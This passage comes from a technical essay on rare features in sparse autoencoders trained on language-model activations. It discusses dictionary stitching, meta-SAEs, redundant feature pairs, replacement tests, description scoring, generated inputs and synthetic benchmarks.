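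A low rate of return also does not show that the pool is finite. About 1,600 of the features in each GPT-2 dictionary were unstable. If each returns in at most 5% of other SAEs, the pool must contain at least 32,000 features. These could be separate concepts, or arbitrary directions in a continuous space that has no natural units. If the pool is finite, each additional SAE would eventually contribute fewer new features. Nine SAEs are too few to test this on Pythia-160M, since they would have covered only about half of the hypothetical 290,000 features. With 96 SAEs, a feature that had a 7% chance of returning in each other SAE would be missing from all 95 others only about 0.1% of the time. Features that are still unique would therefore have to come from a much larger pool, or from no fixed pool.

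## Evidence from dictionaries of different sizes

Comparing a small SAE with a larger one trained on the same activations gives better evidence of whether a feature is needed for reconstruction than retraining with a new seed, which only shows whether the feature returns. If the larger SAE's additional features are variants of features in the smaller one, the smaller SAE should already reconstruct most of what they contribute. If they represent new concepts, the smaller SAE should reconstruct activations poorly on the inputs where they fire.

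### Adding features to a smaller dictionary

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bussmann and Leask introduced a test called SAE stitching. They take a feature from the larger dictionary and find its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. Then they add the feature to the smaller dictionary and measure how the squared error changes over a sample of text.

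Let $r$ be the smaller SAE's residual on an input, and suppose the added feature fires with strength $f$ along the direction $v$. The squared error then changes by

$$\|r - f v\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot v)$$

Adding a feature to the smaller SAE lowers the error if the residual's component along $v$ is larger than $f/2$. This condition holds when the smaller SAE misses the feature's concept, but not when it already reconstructs that concept, because the new feature then adds the same thing again.

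Bussmann and Leask used eight SAEs with an L1 penalty, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. The narrowest had 768 features, and each of the others was twice as wide as the one before, up to 98,304. They added each feature of the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature one, one at a time:

| Highest cosine to the smaller dictionary | Features | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
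| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

They call a feature novel if its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary is 0.7 or less. Features above 0.7, which they call reconstruction features, mostly restate what the smaller dictionary already represents. The cutoff only roughly predicts the measured effect. It misclassifies 4% of the novel features and 32% of the reconstruction features, or 20% of the total. Judged by the error alone, 59% of the features added something to the smaller dictionary, compared with 43% by cosine similarity.

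One novel feature fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on tokens where the "make sure" feature fires than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

Together, the 657 novel features lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The 1,536-feature SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so novel features could account for about half of the improvement.

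Some features may look novel only because the two SAEs started from different weights. To check this, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of the same size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found that 94% of the features had a match above 0.7. Retraining alone would therefore make about 6% of features look novel, far fewer than the 43% in the table. The effect of retraining may be larger for other SAEs. Using the same cutoff for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features reappeared after retraining only 75% of the time on average.

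Leftovers from training also count as novel under the cutoff, because their decoder directions don't resemble any other feature's. But adding a leftover raises the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel features raised it when added, so leftovers are probably uncommon in this small dictionary.

### What the 0.7 cutoff measures

Bussmann and Leask say that they chose 0.7 somewhat arbitrarily, near the point where most features switch from lowering the error to raising it. A short calculation shows why the switch might happen there. Suppose an input contains $v$ with strength $f$, and the smaller SAE has one related feature with direction $u$ and a cosine of $c$ to $v$. Its best reconstruction is $fc\,u$, which leaves the residual $f(v - c\,u)$. The component of this residual along $v$ is

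$$r \cdot v = f(1 - c^2)$$

This is more than $f/2$ if $c^2$ is below one half, or $c$ below about 0.71. Above that point, a feature raises the error. A feature therefore counts as restating if the smaller dictionary represents more than half of its squared length, even if almost half is missing.

An L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which moves the switch to a higher cosine, about 0.79 if $\lambda$ is a fifth of the concept's length. This may explain some of the 281 features that lowered the error despite a cosine above 0.7. Others may fire on inputs where their closest match is inactive, in which case adding them lowers the error at any cosine.

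Leask and colleagues found that the switch happened at about 0.4 on two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features. This may be because several features of the smaller dictionary together represent much of $v$. For example, three perpendicular features, each with a cosine of 0.41 to $v$, together account for half of its squared length. The highest cosine to any single feature can therefore understate how much of a rare feature a dictionary already represents.

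Leask and colleagues also swapped restating features for their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. They linked all pairs of features with a cosine above the cutoff, then swapped each connected group as a unit. Most swaps raised the error, but nearly all lowered L0. A split such as $u \pm \delta$ would lower the error and leave L0 unchanged. Many of the swapped features therefore look more like combinations, such as the earlier "red triangle" example. Consistent with this, some features of the larger dictionary had several matches in the smaller one. However, swapped features have to work alongside features from a different training run, which could raise the error by itself.

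### From narrower features to rarer ones

Neither stitching study sorts its results by firing frequency, so the claim that rarely active features resemble the additional features of a larger dictionary is an inference. It is based on L0, which stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionaries grew 128-fold, meaning that the average feature fired much less often.

Even so, most of these features are not rare. In the 1,536-feature dictionary, the average feature fires on one token in 39. In the largest dictionary, it fires on one token in 2,200, or about 450 times per million tokens.

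For one pair of dictionaries, we can calculate that novel features fire about as often, on average, as restating ones. Bussmann and Leask added the 657 novel features to the 768 features of the smallest SAE, which raised the L0 from 35.2 to 53.1. Adding a feature to a ReLU SAE doesn't change when the others fire, so an average of 17.9 novel features fire on each token, and each fires on 2.7% of tokens on average. The full 1,536-feature dictionary has an L0 of 39.5, so the other 21.6 active features per token are restating ones. There are 879 of these, and each fires on 2.5% of tokens on average.

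Novel features were thus no rarer than restating ones in this comparison. But a few very active features can dominate such averages, and these features fire thousands of times as often as a feature that fires once per million tokens.

Bussmann and Leask continued to find novel features in larger SAEs. They extended the combined dictionary with features from each SAE up to a width of 49,152, adding a feature only if its cosine similarity to every feature already in it was below 0.7. About 40,000 of the 97,536 features in the seven dictionaries, or 41%, ended up in the combined one. These are not necessarily 40,000 separate concepts, because many still had partly overlapping directions. This overlap eventually made reconstruction worse as features from more SAEs were added without retraining the decoder.

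### Breaking decoder directions into parts

If several features of a small dictionary can jointly represent one feature of a larger dictionary, the larger dictionary's decoder directions should be sums of more general directions. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on decoder directions instead of activations. It had to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary using, on average, 4 of its 2,304 "meta-features".

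The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby broke down into several meta-features about sports, one for references to Ireland, and one for words starting with R. The meta-features in a feature for the Android operating system included one for mobile phones and, less obviously, one for Californian cities.

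Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by showing explanations of a feature's meta-features to GPT-4o-mini and asking it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so recognising the general subject would often have been enough to pick the right one.

The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. A small dictionary therefore contains many of the parts that make up a larger one's features.

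The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. If the 2,304 meta-features pointed in random directions, the best four would explain only about 5%, so the decoder directions do share parts. In the Einstein example, Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so something else has to distinguish Einstein from him. The remaining 45% of the variance could contain that information, or it could reflect the limit of about four parts per feature. The 55% is an average over the whole dictionary, and Leask and colleagues don't give a separate figure for rare features.

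Features that combine other features don't fit neatly into the three explanations for rare features. The Einstein feature can be rare even if each of its parts is common. Unlike a variant, it need not be close to any single more active feature, but a few common features added together may make up most of its direction.

### Redundant pairs within one dictionary

Stitching compares two dictionaries, but a variant and the feature it resembles can also be in the same dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) looked for such pairs in more than 600 SAEs. It calls two features redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

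A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation on a token, averaged over all tokens. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. The share of features with a redundant partner depended heavily on the SAE design and the language model. In the most dominant quarter, it reached 28.6% for standard ReLU SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories and 10.3% for those on GPT-2 small. It was minimal for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

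Dominance is different from firing frequency, but a feature's dominance can't exceed the share of tokens it fires on. The dominances of all features add up to 1, so the average in a dictionary of 65,536 features is about 15 in a million. A feature that fires once in a million tokens has at most about a fifteenth of the average dominance and is very unlikely to be in the most dominant quarter of features.

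Redundancy is therefore most common among features that are unlike rare ones. This is some evidence against the view that rare features are mostly near-copies, but the same result could arise if one dominant feature had many rare variants as partners and each variant had only the dominant feature as a partner. This can't be the whole explanation, because the figure rose from 1.64 to 1.87 when Zhang and Wang counted only pairs within the same quarter, which means that dominant features are often redundant with each other.

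The result also depends on how researchers treat features that never fire in the sample. Zhang and Wang excluded redundant pairs containing such a feature. In an analysis of pairs within the same quarter, this removed 39% of the pairs for standard ReLU SAEs and 52% for JumpReLU SAEs. They suggest that these features' decoder directions had stayed close to their random starting values and matched by accident. But independent random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, so it seems more likely that training moved them together. If so, training may also have moved together features that fire just often enough to be kept.

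Redundant features don't always fire on the same tokens. On average, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions lay mostly within the other's. Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for features that add nearly the same direction in separate contexts. In one example from Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74, but between their encoder directions it is only 0.21. The features fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, and fired together on only 7 tokens.

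Similar decoder directions are a better sign that two features fire together when the features come from different dictionaries than when they come from the same one. Leask and colleagues compared the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries and found that decoder similarity closely tracked activation similarity for cosines above 0.5, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. Each dictionary needs its own feature for the same inputs, but a second such feature in one dictionary would be wasteful. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a rare feature fires on the same tokens as a close match in its own dictionary.

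### A replacement test for one rare feature

Researchers can test a single rare feature by asking how much of its contribution a more active feature could supply. Suppose the rare feature adds $f v$ to the reconstruction on a token. We switch it off and let its nearest neighbour, with direction $u$ and a cosine of $c$ to $v$, take over with a new strength $g$. If the rest of the residual is unrelated to both directions, this adds an error of

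$$\|f v - g u\|^2 = f^2 - 2fgc + g^2$$

The error is lowest at $g = fc$, where it equals $f^2(1 - c^2)$. A share of $1 - c^2$ of the feature's squared contribution is therefore lost, even with the best possible strength:

| Cosine to the neighbour | Best strength if the rare feature fired at 10 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 51% |
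| 0.5 | 5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 91% |

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, so it is strong evidence that two features are related. It is not enough to treat them as the same feature, because the neighbour still misses half of what the rare feature adds. The cosine would have to be at least 0.95 to keep the missing share below 10%.

To run the test, a researcher would collect the tokens on which the rare feature fires and measure the error on them with the feature on and with it off. The researcher should refit the neighbour's strength in both cases, since refitting can also remove error unrelated to the rare feature. Averaging the error over all tokens would hide the rare feature's effect.

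The meaning of the result depends on whether the neighbour already fires on those tokens. If the neighbour is silent and the cosine is high, the rare feature is a variant that has split off from it. Switching off the rare feature without refitting the neighbour would then overstate how much the rare feature adds, as in the earlier example of dates. With a cosine of 0.9, refitting the neighbour recovers 81% of the variant's contribution.

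If the neighbour fires as well, the rare feature may be correcting it, and a low cosine doesn't rule this out. Suppose the neighbour fires with strength 10 and the rare feature with strength 2, at a cosine of 0.3. Refitting loses 3.6, which is 91% of the rare feature's squared contribution. But the squared length of their combined contribution is 116, so the loss is only 3% of the total. A faint but separate concept that always occurs alongside the neighbour's concept would give the same numbers.

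A neighbour with a negative cosine can help only if it is already active, because refitting has to lower its activation, which can't go below zero.

Using several neighbours makes it possible to detect combinations that can't be found with only one. The meta-SAE's four parts leave 45% of the variance unexplained on average, about as much as a single neighbour with a cosine of 0.74 would leave. But any GPT-2 activation can be reconstructed exactly from 768 independent directions, so every feature would look replaceable if enough neighbours were used. The number of neighbours therefore has to be small and fixed in advance, and the comparison should include an equal number of random features.

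### What the replacement test misses

The test favours the neighbour because the researcher sets when it activates and how strongly. In actual use, the neighbour's encoder would have to activate on the same tokens as the rare feature. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.95 could supply 90% of the rare feature's contribution even if its encoder can't detect the rare context. In a TopK SAE, researchers can see which feature would replace the rare one by switching the rare one off before the SAE selects the $k$ strongest, so that the next-strongest feature fires instead.

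Squared error also treats every direction as equally important, while the language model may depend on some directions much more than others. If $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation, replacing $f v$ with $fc\,u$ changes the loss by approximately

$$f\,\nabla L \cdot (c\,u - v)$$

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by a similar product of gradient and activation. The model's prediction may depend on the 19% that a neighbour with a cosine of 0.9 can't supply, while the 51% lost at a cosine of 0.7 may have little effect on the output.

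Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and possessives are closer to the second case. Their decoder cosine is 0.74, so replacing one with the other would lose 45% of the squared contribution. But when they added each direction to the model's activations at positions where neither feature fired, both directions raised the model's score for the word "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61), and the two sets of effects had a cosine of 0.94. On these 18 prompts, all from one family, the two features were more interchangeable than their decoder directions suggest.

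A fuller test would therefore also compare the language model's predictions on the tokens where the rare feature fires, with the original reconstruction and with one in which the neighbour replaces the rare feature.

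## Evidence from the inputs that make rare features fire

Researchers have to read the text on which a rare feature fires to find out what it responds to. Comparing dictionaries can't show this, although it can show that the feature's direction is reproducible or useful for reconstruction.

### How researchers describe and score a feature

To describe a feature, researchers run a large sample of text through the language model, record where the feature is active, and look for what those passages have in common. Since a dictionary has too many features for people to describe by hand, a second language model, the explainer, usually writes the descriptions. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows a method in which the explainer gets ten random phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, and writes a label for what the activating phrases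 share. Jiang and colleagues reused 61,521 existing descriptions for an SAE with 65,536 features, but in one experiment they had the 200 most relevant features relabelled because some labels were bad.

A description therefore needs a test. In detection scoring, which Paulo and Belrose used on orphans, a language model predicts from the description which new passages activate the feature. Two common measures of success are

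$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of activating and non-activating passages, $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of each that the scorer labels correctly, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. If half the passages activate the feature, a scorer that labels every passage as activating gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.67.

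F1 also depends on how many activating passages the researcher can find. Suppose a description leads the scorer to accept 90% of activating passages and 10% of non-activating passages. With 100 of each, F1 is 0.90. With 16 activating and 100 non-activating passages, it is 0.71, although the description is just as good. Rare features often have few activating passages, and this alone can make their F1 scores lower than those of common features.

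Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well, but weaker ones were less specific. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Researchers can set weak activations aside when they have 1,000 examples, but if they have only five, they can't tell whether those five are typical.

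### Which features the averages leave out

Many studies skip features with too few examples. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, skipped any feature that was active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. If each fragment has 64 tokens, the sample contains 3.2 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens would be active in about three fragments and would almost certainly be skipped.

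*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that edit text to activate chosen features, dropped features that fire on fewer than 10 tokens per million (0.001%). This cutoff would remove between 1% and 16% of the features in the Pythia-160M dictionary for which Song and colleagues reported frequencies. The range is wide because they reported frequencies in groups, and the cutoff falls inside one of them.

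*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looks specifically at rarity, but its sampling can leave out the rarest features. It tested only features that fired at least 20 times in 16 million tokens, drawn from a dictionary of 2 million features. A feature with a true frequency of one in a million tokens would pass this filter about 19% of the time.

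Average interpretability scores from such samples are weak evidence about features that fire at most once per million tokens. Including those features could lower the averages considerably, since Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the features in their very-low-frequency cluster. The size of the drop would depend on how many features like these the dictionary contains.

### Rarer concepts in larger dictionaries

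If some rare features track narrow concepts, larger dictionaries should contain features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found this in their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They took names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, estimated how often each occurred in the training data, and checked which had a feature. A dictionary with N living features was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below 1/N.

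With the numbers of living features from earlier, this puts the halfway point at a little under one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. By extrapolation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living features.

Even the largest of these dictionaries lacks features for some concepts the language model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction can still contain information about the others, because several broader features can combine to represent one borough.

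The link between a concept's frequency and the dictionary size it needs is good evidence that some rare features track narrow concepts. If a dictionary used all its extra width for new variants of common features, it would not keep gaining features for rarer concepts. The link doesn't show how many rare features track narrow concepts, because Templeton and colleagues started with concepts and looked for features, and even a complete set of features for elements, cities, animals and foods would be a tiny part of a dictionary with millions of features. To estimate the share, researchers would have to choose rare features at random and identify what each one tracks.

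Another way to find rare concepts is to make them less rare in the training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained SAEs on text from a single subdomain, which they selected by searching for passages with similar meanings. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of subdomain text, an SAE trained on the subdomain sees 100 times as many examples of it in the same amount of training. That SAE would also need a far smaller dictionary, according to the relationship that Templeton and colleagues found.

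Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the loss averages over examples. They used a tilted average,

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_j}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss on example $j$ and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. Each example's influence on training is proportional to $e^{t\mathcal{L}_j}$, so with $t = 1$, an example whose loss is higher by 2 counts about 7.4 times as much. Inputs with concepts that the SAE does not yet represent tend to have high losses, so they get more weight.

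The specialised SAEs represented more of the subdomain's rare concepts than general-purpose ones did. In a test on short biographies, removing gender-related features raised a classifier's accuracy on its worst-performing group by 12.5%. These results support the view that general-purpose SAEs miss real concepts because the concepts are rare, but are less informative about the rare features that those SAEs do contain.

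### A rare feature with a near-perfect score

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) started with features instead of concepts. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They then wrote and scored descriptions for 99.5% of the features, using a sample of 500,000 token positions. They put half of the patients in the set for writing descriptions and the other half in the set for scoring them, so that no patient's reports appeared in both.

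Only 1.8% of features had an F1 above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. But Bouzid and colleagues saw no correlation between how often a feature fired and its score. The two most active features they discuss fired on 99.3% and 86.8% of positions and scored only 0.40 and 0.67. A scorer that accepted every example in a balanced set would also get 0.67. By contrast, a feature described as "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high) fired on only 159 of the 500,000 positions and scored 0.97.

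That feature, number 13515, is rare for this dictionary. It fires on 159 of 500,000 positions, while the average feature fires on 1.6% of positions, about 49 times as often, because the SAE has an average of 256 active features per position. But its rate of 318 per million is far higher than that of the rarest features in large language-model dictionaries. A feature that fires once in a million positions would be too rare in this sample to describe or score.

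The score probably depends on few examples. Bouzid and colleagues drew the activating samples for scoring from the strongest fifth of activations. If about 80 of the 159 firings came from patients in the scoring set, the strongest fifth would contain 16. One mistake would then give an F1 of 0.97. If that mistake was a miss, the scorer recognised 15 of 16 activating samples, and its true hit rate could be as low as 70%.

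Several of the rare features with high scores also have a much more active counterpart with almost the same description:

| Feature | Description | Firings in 500,000 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13515 | Elevation of the hemidiaphragm | 159 | 0.97 |
| 7458 | Elevation of the hemidiaphragm on imaging studies | 14,739 | 0.82 |
| 12585 | Unfolded or tortuous thoracic aorta | 322 | 0.93 |
| 13113 | Unfolding or tortuosity of the thoracic aorta | 478 | 0.87 |
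| 1336 | Aortic tortuosity or calcification | 11,796 | 0.86 |

Bouzid and colleagues note the repetition among high-scoring features and suggest that feature splitting or composition may cause it. Feature 13515 could respond to one wording, or to one token within the phrase, while feature 7458 covers the finding more generally. Feature 13515 would then be a variant of feature 7458, despite its near-perfect score.

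This is more plausible because the SAE is a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first group of features also has to reconstruct the input on its own. Bouzid and colleagues accidentally reversed the group sizes, which put half of the dictionary in the first group. Judging by their numbers, feature 7458 is in that group and feature 13515 is not. Feature 7458 therefore had to help represent the finding without feature 13515, and feature 13515 could reduce the loss by adding whatever was missing. But the missing part could also be a separate concept, and comparing the two features' decoder directions and activations in the released SAE would be a better test.

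The scoring test could not have ruled out a variant, because the non-activating samples were random. Feature 7458 fires on 2.9% of positions, so only about three of 100 random samples would involve its version of the finding. If the description fit feature 7458 just as well, and the scorer wrongly accepted those three along with all 16 activating samples, F1 would still be 0.91. About a fifth of the time, a random set would contain at most one such sample, and F1 would be 0.97 or higher.

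A good description of a feature's inputs also doesn't guarantee that the feature affects the output as the description suggests. Bouzid and colleagues added features' decoder directions to MAIRA-2's activations and had a language model judge the changes in the reports. Among 50 features with an F1 above 0.85, rarer ones tended to produce smaller changes of the intended kind (a rank correlation of 0.40 between frequency and effect). A feature for scoliosis that fired on 486 positions had an F1 of 0.90, but adding its direction almost never introduced scoliosis and often changed other parts of the report. This feature meets the input half of the definition that Ronge and colleagues proposed but appears not to meet the output half. This could be partly because the intervention used a fixed strength, which may suit some features better than others.

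### Writing new inputs for a feature

When a sample contains few activating passages, researchers can try to write more. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to do this from a direction alone, a method related to earlier work on activation inversion. They insert the direction $v$ into the copy's activations, and the copy writes a short text $x$. The original model then reads the text, and training rewards the copy for a high value of

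$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$. No description or human label is necessary, and running the SAE on the text shows directly whether it activates the feature.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the method on the encoder directions of 512 features they had not used in training, from an SAE with about 131,000 features. They divided the 512 features into four equal groups by how often they fire and generated 64 texts for each feature. The last column compares the strongest activation in those texts with the strongest in 10 million tokens of ordinary text.

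| Frequency group | Fired by one text | Fired by the best of 8 | Fired by the best of 64 | Median strength, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 50% | 62% | 76% | 37% |
| Second | 93% | 97% | 99% | 104% |
| Third | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Most frequent | 93% | 98% | 100% | 101% |

The method works very well for all but the rarest group. In a dictionary of 2 million features, where the average feature is narrower, the best of eight texts made 18% of the features in the rarest group fire and 79% of those in the most frequent group.

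The features in these failures do fire on ordinary text, so the failures don't mean that they are training leftovers. In a random sample of 1,998 features, 231 did not fire on any of eight texts. In 60.8 million tokens of ordinary text, the same 231 fired a median of 2,760 times, or about 45 times per million tokens. Their median peak activation was 8.6 times the threshold for firing. When another language model was given 16 activating passages for each feature instead of its direction, it wrote texts that activated 84.5% of the rarest group, compared with 62.4% for the trained copy on the same features.

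The method's failure rate also varied with what a feature responds to. It failed for 1.6% of features that track a topic, 38% of features that respond to a place in a template, and 25% of features that respond to lists and tables. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the direction doesn't contain enough information about the context in which the template, list and table features fire.

Variants could cause failures for a related reason. Suppose a rare feature's encoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a common feature's. An activation that points along the common direction gets 90% of the maximum reward, even if the rare feature's bias keeps it from firing. The texts that failed were coherent, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe their subject as "adjacent" to the feature's usual one. Checking whether these texts activated a more common feature with a similar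 direction would test this explanation.

Generated texts are also a poor basis for describing features. When an explainer wrote descriptions from 16 generated texts, the scorer could use them to recognise 38% of new activating passages, compared with 71% when the explainer saw 16 passages of ordinary text. The descriptions based on generated texts were too narrow, probably because the texts for a feature resembled one another. Choosing a more varied set of 16 from the 64 generated texts barely helped.

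For the rarest group, descriptions based on ordinary text had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for all features. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues repeated the test with other passages, the rarest group's accuracy fell to 0.71, partly because fewer of its features had activating passages in the second set. So these features are only somewhat harder to describe than others. But many of them fire dozens of times per million tokens, and the result may not hold for features with only a few examples.

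Generated text is therefore most useful for testing a feature's description. If a feature fires on five passages about a rare mineral, a researcher can ask a language model for new sentences that mention the mineral in other styles and contexts, and check whether they activate the feature. This also addresses whether a feature fires reliably on text that matches its description, which Templeton and colleagues found difficult to measure at scale.

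### Few examples and repeated documents

A few passages can fit many descriptions. Suppose an explainer can recognise 10,000 independent properties of a text, each present in 5% of documents. Three unrelated documents would share about 1.25 properties on average by chance ($10{,}000 \times 0.05^3$), so the explainer would often find a plausible description for a feature that fires by accident. Five unrelated documents would share only about 0.003. The automatically generated descriptions of unstable features, many of them about spelling, show that explainers can find a pattern even when another training run would group the same inputs differently.

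New examples narrow down the possibilities, but slowly. If a description correctly predicts all of $n$ new activating passages, its true hit rate is at least $0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence:

| New passages, all predicted correctly | Lowest plausible hit rate | Tokens needed at one firing per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 2 million |
| 5 | 55% | 5 million |
| 10 | 74% | 10 million |
| 20 | 86% | 20 million |
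| 50 | 94% | 50 million |

These bounds hold only if the passages are independent. Web text contains copied articles, licences, page templates and forum signatures, so a rare feature can fire 20 times on copies of one document. If 20 firings come from two separate documents, the first row applies, not the fourth. A feature may also respond to an incidental detail the copies share, such as a misplaced line break, while the explainer describes the article's subject.

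Some of the examples that researchers use do repeat in this way. Among the features that De Schamphelaere and colleagues sampled, most pairs of strongly activating passages shared no three-token sequence, but a few overlapping passages from the same document accounted for most of the average overlap. They also labelled 180 of the 1,998 features "single-source", presumably because the activating passages came from one source. The trained copy still wrote text that activated about 91% of these. If that reading of the label is right, most of these features respond to text beyond the one document in their sample.

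Bouzid and colleagues split the data by patient so that an explainer and a scorer don't see the same patient's reports, but samples within each side of the split still aren't necessarily independent of each other. A patient with a raised hemidiaphragm may have ten X-rays whose reports repeat the same sentence. The 159 firings of feature 13515 could come from many patients or from a few.

### Testing a description against the common feature's inputs

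A test for variants has to include passages that activate the suspected parent, the more active feature that the rare one may repeat, but not the rare feature itself. Random passages seldom contain the parent's subject, as in the hemidiaphragm example, so a description of the parent can pass a standard test as a description of the rare feature:

| Passages | Correct answer for the rare feature | Answer from a description of the parent |
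|---|---|---|
| Rare feature fires | Accept | Accept |
| Random text | Reject | Reject |
| Parent fires, rare feature does not | Reject | Accept |

Before testing, the researcher should group the rare feature's activating passages by source and keep one from each. Removing near-duplicates from different sources requires a measure of overlap. For one of their analyses, De Schamphelaere and colleagues dropped passages that shared at least 20% of their distinct three-token sequences with a passage already used. The real sample size is the number of passages that remain.

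The researcher then writes the description from some of the sources and tests it on the others. The best candidate for the parent is a more active feature with a similar decoder direction. Features that often fire elsewhere in the same documents are also worth checking, because the rare feature may fire in place of its parent, leaving the parent inactive on those tokens.

Given 20 passages that activate the rare feature and 20 that activate only the parent, a scorer that guesses would get about 20 of the 40 right, and would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. If a scorer using a description of the rare feature does better than this, the description identifies something that distinguishes the rare feature's inputs from the parent's other inputs.

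If the parent is active in both sets, its activation should be about equally strong in each. Otherwise, a rare feature that responds to the same content as its parent but has a higher threshold could appear to track a separate concept. For example, if a near-copy of a storm feature fires only on that feature's strongest inputs, storms would probably be more central to those texts than to the others, and a scorer could detect that difference.

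If too few passages activate the rare feature, a language model can create more tests by editing existing passages. It can add the detail in the feature's description to a passage that activates only the parent, which is easy to find, or remove that detail from a passage that activates the rare feature. Both edits keep the parent's subject the same. If the description is right, the rare feature should start firing after the first edit and stop after the second. Checking an edited passage takes only one run through the model being studied, so even a feature with five natural examples can have dozens of tests.

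## Evidence from synthetic data and untrained models

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a trained language model represents, so the tests so far can only infer what a rare feature is from indirect evidence. In a synthetic experiment, researchers choose the concepts themselves and assign each one a direction and a frequency. They generate activations by adding the directions of the concepts present, and train an SAE on them. They can then compare every learned feature with the true concepts.

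In principle, this comparison can determine what a rare feature is. It is a narrow-concept feature if its direction and firings match a true concept, and no feature that fires more often matches that concept. It is a variant if its best match is also the best match of a feature that fires more often. It is a leftover if it matches no concept better than chance.

Researchers have also trained SAEs on language models with random weights. These models process real text but have learned nothing from it, so the features show what an SAE can produce when the model has no learned concepts.

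### A benchmark with 16,384 known concepts

*SynthSAEBench* places 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with directions as close to perpendicular as the space allows. Concept frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of inputs down to about 1 in 2,000. Some concepts tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the 16,384 are arranged in 128 trees. A child concept can be present only if its parent is, two children of the same parent never occur together, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. An average input contains 34 concepts.

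The SAEs have only 4,096 features because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than there are concepts. The benchmark compares ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK, and Matching Pursuit. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations in a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. Matching Pursuit picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

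No SAE design recovers the concepts perfectly. Matryoshka features detect their best-matching concepts most accurately, but their average F1 reaches only about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reach 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contain information that the SAEs don't extract.

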